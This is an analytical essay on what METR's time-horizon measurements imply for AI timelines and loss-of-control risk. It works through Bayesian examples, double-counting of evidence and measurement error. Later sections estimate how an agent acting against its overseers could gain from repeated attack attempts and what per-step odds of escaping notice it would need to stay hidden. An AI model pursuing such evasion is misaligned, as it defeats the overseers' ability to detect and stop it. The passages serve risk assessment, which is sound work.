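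METR's curve is like the barometer. Let G be the hypothesis that AI's real-world autonomy, meaning what agents can do outside tests with little human help, is growing fast. Let E be the observation that the curve is steep. Suppose G has a probability of 0.5 before anyone sees the curve, and that the other probabilities depend on G as follows:

| | If G is true | If G is false |
|---|---|---|
| E, a steep curve | 0.9 | 0.3 |
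| Short timelines | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Loss of control | 0.3 | 0.1 |

These numbers are illustrative and are not estimates of any real risk. They give the following update:

1. The likelihood ratio of E for G is 0.9 / 0.3 = 3. The odds on G go from 1:1 to 3:1, so its probability rises from 0.5 to 0.75.
2. The probability of short timelines was 0.35. It is now 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.475.
3. The probability of loss of control was 0.20. It is now 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.25.

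A person can legitimately raise both probabilities on the basis of the same steep curve. A flat curve would have lowered them, to about 0.16 for short timelines and 0.125 for loss of control, so anyone who treats a steep curve as bad news has to accept that a flat one would have been good news.

The measurement supports G more strongly than it supports either conclusion. The likelihood ratio of E is 3 for G, but only 1.68 for short timelines and 1.33 for loss of control. Roche and Shogenji, in *Dwindling Confirmation*, prove that support generally weakens in this way when evidence bears on a hypothesis only through another one. Philosophers disagree about how to measure support, but the result holds on all 13 main measures that the paper lists.

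Even if measurements of task length made G certain, they would raise the probability of loss of control only to 0.3. Raising it further would require evidence about something else, such as models' aims or the quality of oversight.

The hardest number to estimate is the probability of a steep curve if G is false, because "G is false" covers every other way a steep curve could have come about, including ways no one has thought of. Steele and Werndl call such a hypothesis a catch-all and point out that it is hard to say what we should expect to observe if it is true. If the figure were 0.6 instead of 0.3, the likelihood ratio would fall to 1.5, and the probability of short timelines would rise only to 0.40 and that of loss of control only to 0.22. If it were 0.9, the curve would support neither conclusion. Reasons to doubt the curve therefore weaken both conclusions.

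### The same data for two purposes

Climate scientists also worry about using data twice. Their models contain quantities that physics does not determine, such as how strongly aerosols (industrial particles in the air) cool the planet. Modellers calibrate these quantities by choosing the values that best fit the temperature record. Many climate scientists say that the same record can't then be used as evidence for the model.

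Steele and Werndl disagree, and use a simple case to explain why. One family of models contains the 16 straight lines y = αt + β, plus some random error, where α and β can each be 1, 2, 3 or 4. A rival family has the same 16 combinations but uses t² instead of t. Data make some members of a family more probable than others, which is calibration. The same data can also support one family over the other. The probability of the data under a family is the average of their probability under each of its 16 members, weighted by how plausible each member was beforehand. The data support the family with the higher average.

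A single update revises both the timeline estimate and the estimate of loss-of-control risk, so the measurement isn't counted twice. Averaging across a family also limits how much one lucky member can help it, since one excellent fit among 15 terrible ones doesn't raise the average much.

Steele and Werndl find the same reasoning in climate research. In 2002, Harvey and Kaufmann compared models with both natural and human influences to models with only human ones. The models that best matched the past two and a half centuries of warming all included both. Harvey and Kaufmann also used the same data to halve the plausible range for the aerosol effect, from between 0 and −3 to between 0 and −1.5.

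Kwa and colleagues also properly used the same set of horizons twice, to estimate the doubling time and to show that exponential growth fits better than linear growth. But data can be used to set the parameters of two families of models without favouring either. For example, titotal's two superexponential curves both fitted METR's points well, so the likelihood ratio between them was close to 1, although their forecasts were very different.

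The philosopher John Worrall objects that data used to build a specific theory within an accepted framework support only that theory, not the framework. Steele and Werndl reply that this is true if everyone already accepts the framework, because the framework then has no further support to gain. Worrall's conclusion doesn't follow when the framework is itself in question, as exponential growth is. In a later paper, *Model-Selection Theory*, Steele and Werndl call the general rule against double-counting too crude.

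They take more seriously a different worry, that past data may have no bearing on the future. If each possible past is equally likely under every hypothesis about the future, all the likelihood ratios are 1, and using the data even once means "counting the data one too many times". A forecaster might think that progress after 2026 depends almost entirely on how fast chip factories expand, and that the past curve is no evidence of how fast they will. For this forecaster, short timelines would be equally probable whether G is true or false, so the curve would not affect the forecast. The same forecaster could still use the curve to judge what today's models can do without help. Its relevance therefore has to be checked separately for each conclusion.

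### Counting the curve twice

Steele and Werndl describe a detective who finds an expensive earring and strands of hair at a murder scene and concludes that the rich lady visiting the manor is the most plausible culprit. The detective then looks at the earring and hair again and concludes that the lady is even more likely to be guilty. Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct for independent pieces of evidence, but using the same evidence twice wrongly multiplies its ratio by itself.

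Doing this with the steep curve gives a ratio of 3 × 3 = 9, with these results:

| | Before E | E counted once | E counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Short timelines | 0.35 | 0.475 | 0.55 |
| Loss of control | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.28 |

A separate measurement would give exactly the figures in the last column if it were as strong as METR's and independent of it once we know whether G is true. The arithmetic alone therefore can't show whether someone has made a mistake, so we have to check where the second ratio came from.

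People are more likely to count the same chart twice by accident, through the starting probability, than on purpose. The 0.5 for G has to be what someone would believe without the chart, but most people who follow AI saw METR's chart long ago, and their gut feeling already reflects it. If they start from that feeling and then update on the chart, they repeat the detective's mistake. Steele and Werndl suggest working out what one would have believed if the evidence were unknown, though they admit that philosophers disagree about how to do this.

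In *Error and Inference* (2011), the statistician Christian Robert says that statisticians should ideally use the data only once, to update every unknown in a model together. In practice, he adds, they often update in steps, each depending on earlier decisions that the same data influenced. Forecasting has the same problem. Someone who picks a doubling time in January, a required horizon in April and a risk estimate in June may rely on measurements of the same few AI models each time without noticing. Listing the observations behind each number would show the overlap.

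### Agreement that comes from the same curve

Suppose a reader sees METR's chart, then a forecast by the AI Futures Project, then a risk assessment by METR. All three point towards fast progress, but the forecast and the assessment both rely partly on the chart. If the reader updates on each as if it were independent, they count the chart up to three times and see more corroboration than there is.

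Engineers who combine readings from many sensors call this double counting "data incest" or "rumor propagation". *Decentralized Gaussian Mixture Fusion through Unified Quotient Approximations* (2019) warns that sensors that don't account for shared information produce overconfident, wrong estimates. *Removal of Data Incest in Multi-agent Social Learning in Social Networks* (2013) traces the failure to agents not knowing who got information from whom. The overlap can be partial. In *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* (2014), a study of how to combine opinions about trust, double counting occurs whenever the evidence behind one opinion depends on the evidence behind another.

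*A normative approach to radicalization in social networks* (2023) applies the idea to conversations. If Anna tells a friend something and the friend later reports his overall opinion back to her, she hears her own information again, so the friend should leave out whatever came from her. *Loopy Belief Propagation for Approximate Inference* (2013) describes an algorithm by the computer scientist Judea Pearl in which the message to each neighbour combines everything except what that neighbour sent. But if Anna and her friend both know Susan, the information can still travel from Anna to Susan to the friend and back to Anna, and removing it takes a further correction.

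Many AI forecasters are in Susan's position. Kwa led the first measurement of the horizon and later built a timelines model, and Cotra forecasts the horizon while working at METR. Their opinions are still worth having, but a reader should update only on the part of each opinion that they would still hold if no one had ever published the curve.

After E, timeline forecasters expect earlier dates and risk assessors are more worried, but by the same test, their agreement is not evidence that the curve was right. In the example, people who see a steep curve arrive at 0.475 and 0.25 whether or not G is true, so their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the probability of G stays at 0.75.

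If short timelines came true, that would be strong evidence for G and would raise its probability from 0.75 to about 0.95. A forecast of short timelines derived from the curve adds no new information, so it should not raise that probability. Raising it to 0.95 because of the forecast would mean treating the forecast as if it were the event.

Real corroboration is often partial. Suppose another laboratory reruns METR's tasks on the same models and also finds a steep curve. Given METR's result, the probability of this second finding might be 0.95 if G is true. It might still be perhaps 0.8 if G is false, because any fault in the tasks would mislead both laboratories. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.2, which raises the probability of G only from 0.75 to 0.78. An independent result as strong as the first would have raised it to 0.90.

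In a summary of their work for the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, Barbara Osimani and Jürgen Landes represent this overlap by linking all reports from one source to the single question of whether the source is reliable. Their paper *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) discusses exceptions to the idea that varied evidence supports a hypothesis more than repeated evidence does. For example, if a bad instrument gives random readings, several matching readings from one instrument suggest that it is a good one.

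Claveau and Grenier found so many exceptions that they call the principle at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb". Landes (2021) argues in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence* that some of Claveau's counterexamples disappear with a better measure of how independent the sources are. The dispute has limited bearing on METR's curve because a fault in a set of tasks would be much the same in every run, so matching results from repeated runs would do little to rule it out.

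### Multiplying the two conclusions

Short timelines and people's loss of control both depend on G, so they are not independent. Multiplying their probabilities (0.475 × 0.25 = 0.119) therefore does not give the correct probability that both happen.

Reichenbach's example was a travelling theatre company whose leading man and leading lady usually eat together. The restaurant's food is tainted one time in ten. Each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 if the food is tainted and 0.1 if it isn't, so each is ill 17% of the time. Both are ill 7.3% of the time, compared with 2.9% if their illnesses were independent, because one tainted meal often affects them both.

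The calculation for AI works the same way. Suppose short timelines and loss of control are independent once we know whether G is true. The probability of both is then 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 if G is true and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 if it is false. After E, the probability of both is 0.75 × 0.18 + 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.1375. Multiplying the separate probabilities of the two conclusions after E would understate this by about a seventh.

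Wrongly treating the two as independent also overstates the chance that at least one happens, giving 0.61 instead of 0.59. Someone planning for a world with short timelines should put the probability of loss of control in that world at 0.1375 / 0.475, or about 0.29, instead of 0.25.

Answers to different questions about AI shouldn't always move together in this way. In AI Impacts' *Against a General Factor of Doom*, Jeffrey Heninger notes that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano seems to think short timelines make a fast takeoff (a quick move from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it) less likely. Heninger would be surprised if people's answers to all the main questions about AI risk were correlated, and would suspect a general pessimism behind them. In the worked example, the correlation between short timelines and loss of control is less than 0.1 after E. The curve is evidence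 for both, which justifies a modest link between them but not treating them as a package.

### The chained argument

The two conclusions can also be joined in one argument, in which a steep curve implies short timelines, short timelines leave less time for safety work, and less time for safety work raises the risk. This argument uses the curve only in its first step. But an argument of this kind can fail even when each step is sound on its own.

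Roche and Shogenji use a deck of cards to show that evidence can support a claim without supporting everything that claim supports. Learning that a card is a heart raises the probability that it is a red jack from 1/26 to 1/13. Learning that it is a red jack raises the probability that it is a diamond from 1/4 to 1/2. But learning that it is a heart rules out a diamond. Support does pass along a chain if the original evidence affects the probability of each later step only through the step before it.

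The AI chain doesn't meet that condition exactly, because the curve also bears on risk in ways that don't depend on dates. Some of these could lower the risk. For example, if horizons have grown partly because developers have become better at directing their models, the growth that points to shorter timelines would also be evidence of more obedient AI. Anyone using the chain should check whether such effects are large enough to reverse the conclusion.

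To test the chain with numbers, suppose that short timelines add ten percentage points to the risk because people have less time to prepare:

| Probability of loss of control | Short timelines | Longer timelines |
|---|---|---|
| If G is true | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| If G is false | 0.19 | 0.09 |

With the earlier probabilities of short timelines, these figures average 0.3 if G is true and 0.1 if it is false, as before. They can also be written as a formula:

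risk = 0.09 + 0.15 × P(G) + 0.10 × P(short timelines)

This gives 0.20 before E and 0.25 after. Of the five-percentage-point increase, 1.25 points come from having less time and 3.75 from what AI can do in either case. The curve contributes to both terms without being double counted, because faster growth in autonomy has two different effects and each is counted once. The lost time also raises the probability that both outcomes occur from 0.1375 to about 0.16.

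The mistake is to follow the chain to the end and then count the curve again as separate evidence for a step it has already supported. Raising the probability of short timelines a second time, from 0.475 to 0.55, increases the risk to almost 0.26 without any new observation. A subtler version of the mistake is to start from 0.25 and add 1.25 percentage points for the lost time, although the 0.25 already includes them. This is easy to do with other people's estimates, because probabilities of loss of control are often published without the timelines behind them.

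The chain is a fairly weak argument on its own. In this example, the route through timelines raises the risk only from 0.20 to a little over 0.21. It would matter more if lost time added 30 percentage points instead of 10, but that depends on how much safety work people could do with the extra years, which METR's curve doesn't measure.

### Refusing to use the curve for risk

It is also a mistake to try to avoid these errors by letting only timeline forecasters use the curve and asking risk assessors to find other evidence. A probability of 0.475 for short timelines implies a probability of 0.75 for G, while a probability of 0.20 for loss of control implies a probability of 0.5 for G. A person who held both figures would be assigning two different probabilities to G.

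This breaks the principle of total evidence, introduced by Rudolf Carnap and others, that a probability should take account of all the relevant evidence a person has. Schurz (2024), in *The Principle of Total Evidence*, defends it with a proof by the statistician I. J. Good. In his example, a hiker in a sunny area has to decide whether to pack an umbrella. The probability of rain is 0.2, but it rises to 0.95 if the barometer has fallen and drops to 0.15 if it hasn't. Packing the umbrella gains 3 points if it rains and loses 1 point if it stays dry.

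A hiker who ignores the barometer should leave the umbrella at home, because packing it has an expected value of −0.2. If the barometer falls, that value rises to 2.8, so the best policy is to pack the umbrella only then. Good proved that following the evidence never has a lower expected value than ignoring it, and has a higher one whenever the evidence could change the best choice. This holds whatever values a person assigns to the outcomes, provided the probabilities are sound and the evidence is almost free to get. METR's curve is public, so it meets the second condition.

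Suppose a precaution costs 22 units and would fully prevent a loss of control that would do 100 units of damage. At the initial risk of 0.20, the precaution isn't worth buying. A steep curve raises the risk to 0.25, and buying the precaution then brings an expected gain of 3 units. A flat curve lowers the risk to 0.125, so the precaution still isn't worth buying. Since a steep curve had a probability of 0.6, buying only after a steep curve gains 1.8 units on average, compared with nothing for an assessor who ignores the curve.

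The principle also requires assessors to use any evidence they have that is more direct. If a test shows what a particular model can do against a company's real defences, the model's time horizon may add little. No one can run such a test on a model that hasn't been built yet, so for future models the curve may be among the best evidence available on both questions.

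## Measurement errors that would weaken both conclusions

METR's curve supports short timelines and loss of control only as evidence about AI's real-world autonomy, so measurement errors that make it look steep without fast growth in autonomy weaken both conclusions. In the worked example, raising the chance of such a misleading curve from 0.3 to 0.6 lowers the probability of short timelines to 0.40 and of loss of control to 0.22, which removes three-fifths of the increase each had received from the curve.

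Errors that grow with task length, or that affect newer models more than older ones, would weaken both conclusions. So would a gap between test results and performance on ordinary work, if it widened as models improved. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor leaves the growth rate unchanged.

### How well METR knows the lengths of its tasks

METR lacks a valid human time for 29% of the 228 tasks in version 1.1 and uses an expert's estimate instead, according to Fithian and his co-author Drew Nguyen, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley. In METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026), Thomas Kwa relays a colleague's warning that most of the longer tasks lack measured times. If METR consistently guessed those times too high or too low, it could misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025.

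Alexander Barry, in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, estimated that about four in five timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about four in five of the researchers' guesses fall within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest are more likely to have been overestimated than underestimated, so a model that solves them gets too much credit.

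To estimate the size of this effect, Barry added extra noise to the task lengths, watched how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The correction lowers the best models' 50% horizons by perhaps 30%, though he couldn't rule out anything between no change and 60%. It makes little difference to models before Claude Opus 4.5, so the noise may have made the latest part of the curve too steep. For Claude Opus 4.6, the correction cuts the horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, or to 5 hours 20 minutes if METR's public tasks are excluded.

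Most of the growth remains even with the lowest of these figures. GPT-4, from March 2023, had a horizon of about four minutes. Going from there to 12 hours in 35 months takes 7.5 doublings, or one every 4.7 months. Going to 5 hours 20 minutes in the same period takes 6.3 doublings, or one every 5.5 months.

ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of the human times barely changed the doubling time, but uncertainty in those times widened the confidence intervals around the horizons by 14%. He couldn't test whether stronger professionals attempted the harder tasks. If so, long tasks would look shorter than they would be for the people who timed the short ones. The true curve would then be steeper than METR's, so this bias would run in the opposite direction from the one Barry found. If the people who timed 12-hour tasks were twice as fast, compared with their peers, as those who timed four-minute tasks,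 the curve would have missed one doubling out of eight and a half.

### Whether every doubling is equally hard

Fithian and Nguyen replaced METR's straight-line link between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a spline, a flexible curve whose shape is fitted to the data. On groups of tasks left out of the fitting, the spline predicted results better than the straight line on all 12 of their scores. It differs from the straight line mainly in being nearly flat for tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes.

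Models from the GPT-4 era, with horizons of two to 15 minutes, could gain a lot of task length from a small gain in ability. This makes part of the trend since 2023 look steeper than the underlying improvement. It can't explain the later growth from o3's 110 minutes to a working week. Those task lengths are all above the range where small gains in ability have this effect, and the horizon still doubled about every four months.

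Fithian and Nguyen don't dispute the exponential growth. Their method also gives each AI system an ability score that doesn't depend on converting difficulty into minutes. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), more closely than the horizons Fithian and Nguyen estimated with a spline. METR's chart may therefore rank models well and track their improvement, even where its labels in minutes and hours are inaccurate.

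Those labels matter most beyond 30 hours, where version 1.1 has no tasks. Fithian and Nguyen see no reason why difficulty should keep rising steadily there. If difficulty flattened again, horizons would shoot up with little real improvement, and if it rose steeply, they would stall while models kept getting better. A forecaster who needs a horizon of a work year has to extrapolate across that whole unmeasured range.

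The shape of the trend over time is just as uncertain. Jonas Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable growth curves to the version 1.1 data. The curves fit the existing data equally well but give very different forecasts. This is a serious problem for predicting dates, but it hardly affects assessments of what a model can do today.

### Few long tasks, and training on similar ones

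Individual tasks can greatly affect a leading model's horizon. When Barry left out the public tasks, which make up about 15% of METR's suite, most models' 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but that of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from RE-Bench, the set of machine learning research problems. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one RE-Bench task that Opus 4.5 had always failed, and on three others the success rate rose from 25–50% to 86–100%.

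Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks gave no sign that the model had memorized them. Barry thinks the scores are genuine and the drop shows how much a few tasks can matter.

A company can also improve its results without training on the test itself. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) counted only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most at the time. Most were cybersecurity contests or machine learning engineering. Companies can generate similar problems or buy them from vendors, and solving just one or two more of the 14 tasks noticeably lengthens a model's horizon. shash42 doesn't accuse the companies of aiming at METR's chart, since they probably have other reasons to train these skills.

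Kwa accepts a general version of this criticism, that developers can turn any task a program can grade into training material. He says that to avoid overstating real-world performance, METR would need to build tasks more realistic than the ones companies train on, which would be hard. A critic of the chart, writing on the news site Transformer, adds that companies also train heavily for benchmarks in other fields, so similar curves there may have the same problem.

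The effect on the two conclusions depends on which skills the training improves. If it improves only machine learning and cybersecurity, the curve exaggerates how well AI handles unfamiliar work. Those gains could still bring forward the automation of coding, since an Automated Coder would mostly do machine learning engineering. They could also make some attacks easier, since an agent needs cybersecurity skills to break into a server.

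METR's scoring method may make a larger difference. In follow-up work described on METR's results page, agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when a program checked it. In METR's first study, agents also did worse on messier tasks. Code can pass every test and still be too poor to use, so an employer who relied on such code would get less help than the measured horizon suggests.

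### Delegated research at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, reports how agents did on tasks that OpenAI's own researchers gave them, broken down by how long each task would take a person. The first two rows below show the estimated rates at which agents succeeded without anyone stepping in, as given in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The last two rows show the results of applying METR's formula to these rates, with each group of tasks placed at the middle of its range of task lengths on a logarithmic scale.

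| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

At 50% reliability, the horizon on delegated research grew 2.6-fold in seven months, or one doubling every five months. That is somewhat slower than METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months but faster than the seven months in its first paper. The best models' horizon on METR's tests is about a working week, 18 times as long as on delegated research.

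At 80% reliability, the implied horizon hardly grew. That figure is sensitive to small changes in the data, because the formula extrapolates far below two hours, the shortest task length in the data. If agents had succeeded on 33% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the implied 80% horizon would have been longer, at 24 minutes, because the fitted curve would have been steeper.

The mix of tasks also changed between March and October. The Rundown AI points out that some of the improvement may therefore come from researchers learning what to delegate. But researchers who trust their agents more may also give them harder work, in which case the success rates would understate the progress. According to The Rundown AI, an earlier set of OpenAI charts, from September, left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. If many of those tasks failed, the charts would make the agents look more successful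 than they were.

An agent's success depends on the kind of work as well as its length. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. The checks may be shorter jobs, which could explain some of the difference. Even so, a single time horizon for "research" would hide that agents are already dependable at watching experiments but still unreliable at some of the engineering.

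In September, Fortune (2026) reported that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. A company that wants faster research may still save most of a day when an agent finishes a task after one correction. An agent acting against its overseers' wishes can't ask them for that correction, so the unassisted success rate is the better guide to autonomy risk.

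### Naam's argument from internal data

Naam takes data from OpenAI and Google as proof that the well-known charts are wrong about both AI's present abilities and its rate of growth. He makes his comparison at 80% reliability, using benchmark horizons converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. His ratios for matched models are 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google, while the original *AI 2027* scenario gave 111 and 114.

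He also estimates that the best models had a converted 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. Naam thinks the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon lengthened much more slowly between June and October than in the forecasts. He attributes this to benchmark designers needing tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, and so selecting work that is tidier than most real work.

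One of Naam's three objections is that the index may not be the ideal measure, but METR's own results lead to much the same gap. The 50% horizon is usually four to six times as long as the 80% horizon, so a 50% horizon of one working week implies an 80% horizon of seven to ten hours, which is 33 to 50 times as long as 12 minutes.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of its rivals. If so, the ratio of 133 could partly result from comparing Anthropic's models with OpenAI researchers' experience of OpenAI's models. Such a lead could not explain the ratio of 33, which compares matched models.

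The objection that some delegated tasks were impossible is stronger. Suppose nobody could have completed 15% of them, perhaps because an idea didn't work or a needed file was missing. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, an agent would have to succeed on 94% of the possible ones. On GPT-5's curve, the 94% horizon is 31 times shorter than the 50% horizon, while the 80% horizon is 5.5 times shorter. The impossible tasks would therefore make the measured 80% horizon more than five times too short. If 20% of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed on only 80% of them all, and any real agent would succeed on fewer.

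Impossible tasks have much less effect on the horizon at 50% reliability. In the same example, they shorten it by a factor of only 1.6, which would reduce the 18-fold gap to about 11-fold. Naam is therefore right that benchmark horizons greatly exceed horizons on delegated research. His case for slow growth is weaker, because it depends on the reliability level at which measurement errors distort the estimates most.

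If the gap between benchmark results and delegated work stays the same size, it delays automation without slowing the growth that leads to it. An 18-fold gap is 4.2 doublings, which take 15 months at METR's latest rate or 21 months at the five-month doubling time from OpenAI's data. The gap also means that today's agents are less autonomous than their test scores suggest. If benchmarks kept improving at METR's rate and delegated work at the slower OpenAI rate, the gap would widen by about half every seven months. The benchmark curve would then become increasingly misleading about real-world growth, although both rates are still fast.

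### Work that no program can score

For the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, models designed AI evaluations. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, but the models are improving at this task. Newsroom America, summarizing a report by MIT Technology Review, says that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier models were "clearly below the bar". The bar must be lower than usefulness, since none of the designs were useful. Ratings like these have no natural unit, so nobody can calculate a doubling time from them to compare with the one for coding. Matt Putz, one of METR's researchers on the update, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

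OpenAI's researchers said similar things in interviews. They criticized their agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop". They attributed the ideas they had sampled from the work behind GPT-6 Astra to people, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of continuing to have better ideas than the agents. These are opinions from one company, but they suggest that the agents' judgment is improving, although it still lags.

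Weak judgment matters more for some outcomes than for others. An AI that chooses poor research directions will delay the automation of research even if it codes perfectly. An AI would also need good judgment to operate undetected for months. But an agent trying to break into a server finds out at once whether a password works, and can keep trying. This task resembles the checkable ones on which METR finds the fastest progress.

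### Reliability for automation and for harm

Kwa says some tasks whose results are hard to check are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. With GPT-5's slope, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have a 98% horizon of about 19 minutes. He also warns that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of automation. The agent might need half as many interventions, but its remaining failures would probably be more complicated and take people longer to fix.

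METR's current tasks can't be used to measure 99% reliability. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, and that if 2% of them were broken, METR would estimate every model's 99% horizon as zero.

*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues, conversely, that a fixed success rate understates progress. People also fail more often on long tasks, so the post compares AI's success rate with people's at each task length. Extrapolating that comparison gave a date of early 2026 for human-level performance on software tasks, or late 2026 with a stronger group of people. OpenAI's October results suggest that even late 2026 is too early for real research, unless its researchers would also fail half of the two-to-four-hour tasks they delegate.

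Some harms need far less reliability than automation does. If an agent has a 10% chance of success on each try, and its tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 is:

1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88

But tries at the same task are usually far from independent. If they were independent, Fithian and Nguyen calculate, about 60% of METR's sets of repeated runs would consist entirely of successes or entirely of failures. The actual share is 83%. An agent that fails once is therefore more likely to fail again. Applying their statistical model to the example gives these results:

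| How the 20 tries are related | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| Independent | 88% |
| Correlation of 0.5 between any two tries | 31% |
| Always the same result | 10% |

An agent that attacks 20 different companies would be closer to the top row than one that makes 20 attempts on the same server. Running many copies of a model helps most when the copies try different targets or methods.

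For a harm that allows many tries, an assessor should therefore look at a lower reliability level than a forecaster of automation would. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, and the same fitted curve implies a 10% horizon of about 39 hours. At the same ratio, a model at METR's 20-hour limit would succeed one time in ten on tasks of around seven working weeks. These extrapolations are rough because, as Kwa points out, METR's formula has too few parameters to fit the top and bottom of the success curve separately.

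The risk of being caught limits how much an agent gains from repeated tries. If each try has a 10% chance of success and a 10% chance of getting the agent shut down, the agent is as likely to be stopped as to succeed. If the chance of a shutdown is 40%, it succeeds first only 20% of the time. Causing a harm that must stay hidden throughout is harder still. To have a 90% chance of getting through 20 steps unnoticed, an agent needs a 99.5% chance of escaping notice at each one. METR's curve offers little evidence about whether agents can do this, because its tasks rarely involve anyone looking for the agent and METR can't measure reliability that high.

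One correction to the curve can move the two conclusions in opposite directions. Barry found that reasonable alternatives to METR's formula lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. In one test, he pretended that Opus 4.6 had solved every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this only improved the model's results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours. A few failures on easy tasks had made the original curve too shallow.

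After that correction, a forecaster waiting for a certain 80% horizon would predict an earlier date, and an assessor comparing the 50% horizon with a safety limit would find the same model a little less worrying. The model has the same abilities under both formulas, so we learn little about it from either change.

An error in the level of the curve changes a forecast date only slightly, but it can change an assessor's verdict. ErnestScribbler considered a systematic error of a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put the 12-hour horizon of Opus 4.6 anywhere from five to 28 hours, a range that includes METR's 20-hour limit. An error in the slope matters less to assessors than to forecasters. If the true doubling time is five months instead of four, an assessor looking six months ahead should expect horizons to grow 2.3-fold instead of 2.8-fold, while a forecaster with 9.4 doublings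 to go would have to push the date back by more than nine months.

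## Whether other evidence confirms the trend independently

A fault in METR's tasks would mislead both forecasters and risk assessors, so both groups need other measures without that fault. Two measures support each other to the extent that their errors have different causes. They can still do so if they test the same models, because the models are what they are meant to measure. They support each other less if developers train on both sets of tasks, or if the same people guess the values that no one can measure.

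In the worked example, a steep curve raised the probability of fast-growing autonomy from 0.5 to 0.75, and a second, equally strong measure with separate causes of error would raise it to 0.90. But if any fault that made METR's curve misleadingly steep has an even chance of affecting the second measure the same way, the chance of a second steep result without fast growth rises from 0.3 to 0.65. The likelihood ratio then falls from 3 to about 1.4, and the second measure raises the probability only to 0.81. That increase is less than two-fifths of what a fully independent measure would provide.

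The available measures overlap with METR's curve to different degrees:

| Measure | Shared with METR's curve | Errors of its own |
|---|---|---|
| Horizons on WeirdML | leading models, METR's kind of curve, machine learning tasks that a program scores | human times that language models estimated |
| Horizons in other domains | METR's staff and method, many of the same models | rough human times, other groups' benchmarks |
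| Capabilities indices | leading models, tasks with clear answers | choice and weighting of benchmarks |
| Staff surveys of uplift | leading models, software and AI research | people misjudging their own speed |
| METR's developer trials | METR's staff, software work | who takes part and what work they bring |
| Revenue | leading models | prices, competition, supply of computing |

### Other task sets and indices

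WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write machine learning code for unusual datasets, gives a doubling time of 4.8 months (about 146 days). That is between METR's 131 days since 2023 and its 196 days since 2019. Because the tasks are different, a few broken or leaked tasks in METR's suite can't explain the growth on both. But a company that trains heavily on machine learning problems would raise its models' scores on both.

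In July 2025 METR applied its method to existing benchmarks in other fields. Horizons on science questions and on mathematics and programming contests were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew about as fast, while the horizon for Tesla's self-driving software doubled only about 0.6 times a year. The comparison supports a fast growth rate across several kinds of computer work, but not any particular horizon in hours. The self-driving result is a reason not to extend even the growth rate to physical tasks.

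Capabilities indices show a similar speedup. According to *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen about twice as fast since reasoning models arrived in the second half of 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on version 1.1 of METR's measurement, puts growth in the time horizon at about 3-fold a year before 2024 and about 10-fold a year since. That is an increase from 1.6 to 3.3 doublings a year, so the horizon's growth rate has also roughly doubled.

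The match makes it unlikely that METR's choice of tasks produced the acceleration. But developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and both measures consist mostly of such problems. If this training improves test scores more than it improves performance on ordinary work, both measures will overstate the acceleration in ordinary work. dprkay (2026) adds in *dprkay's Shortform* that developers train models with benchmarks in mind and benchmark designers react to new models, which might push index scores towards a straight line regardless of the underlying progress.

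### Surveys, trials and revenue

Uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a person's work, is a closer measure of what an AI company needs than a test score is. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated their average coding uplift at 4x, up from 1.25x seven months earlier, while METR's latest trial with outside developers found only 1.04x to 1.2x. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* cites both results. Both could be roughly right, because METR's figures are probably too low given who declined to take part, and Anthropic's staff had better models and were describing their own work.

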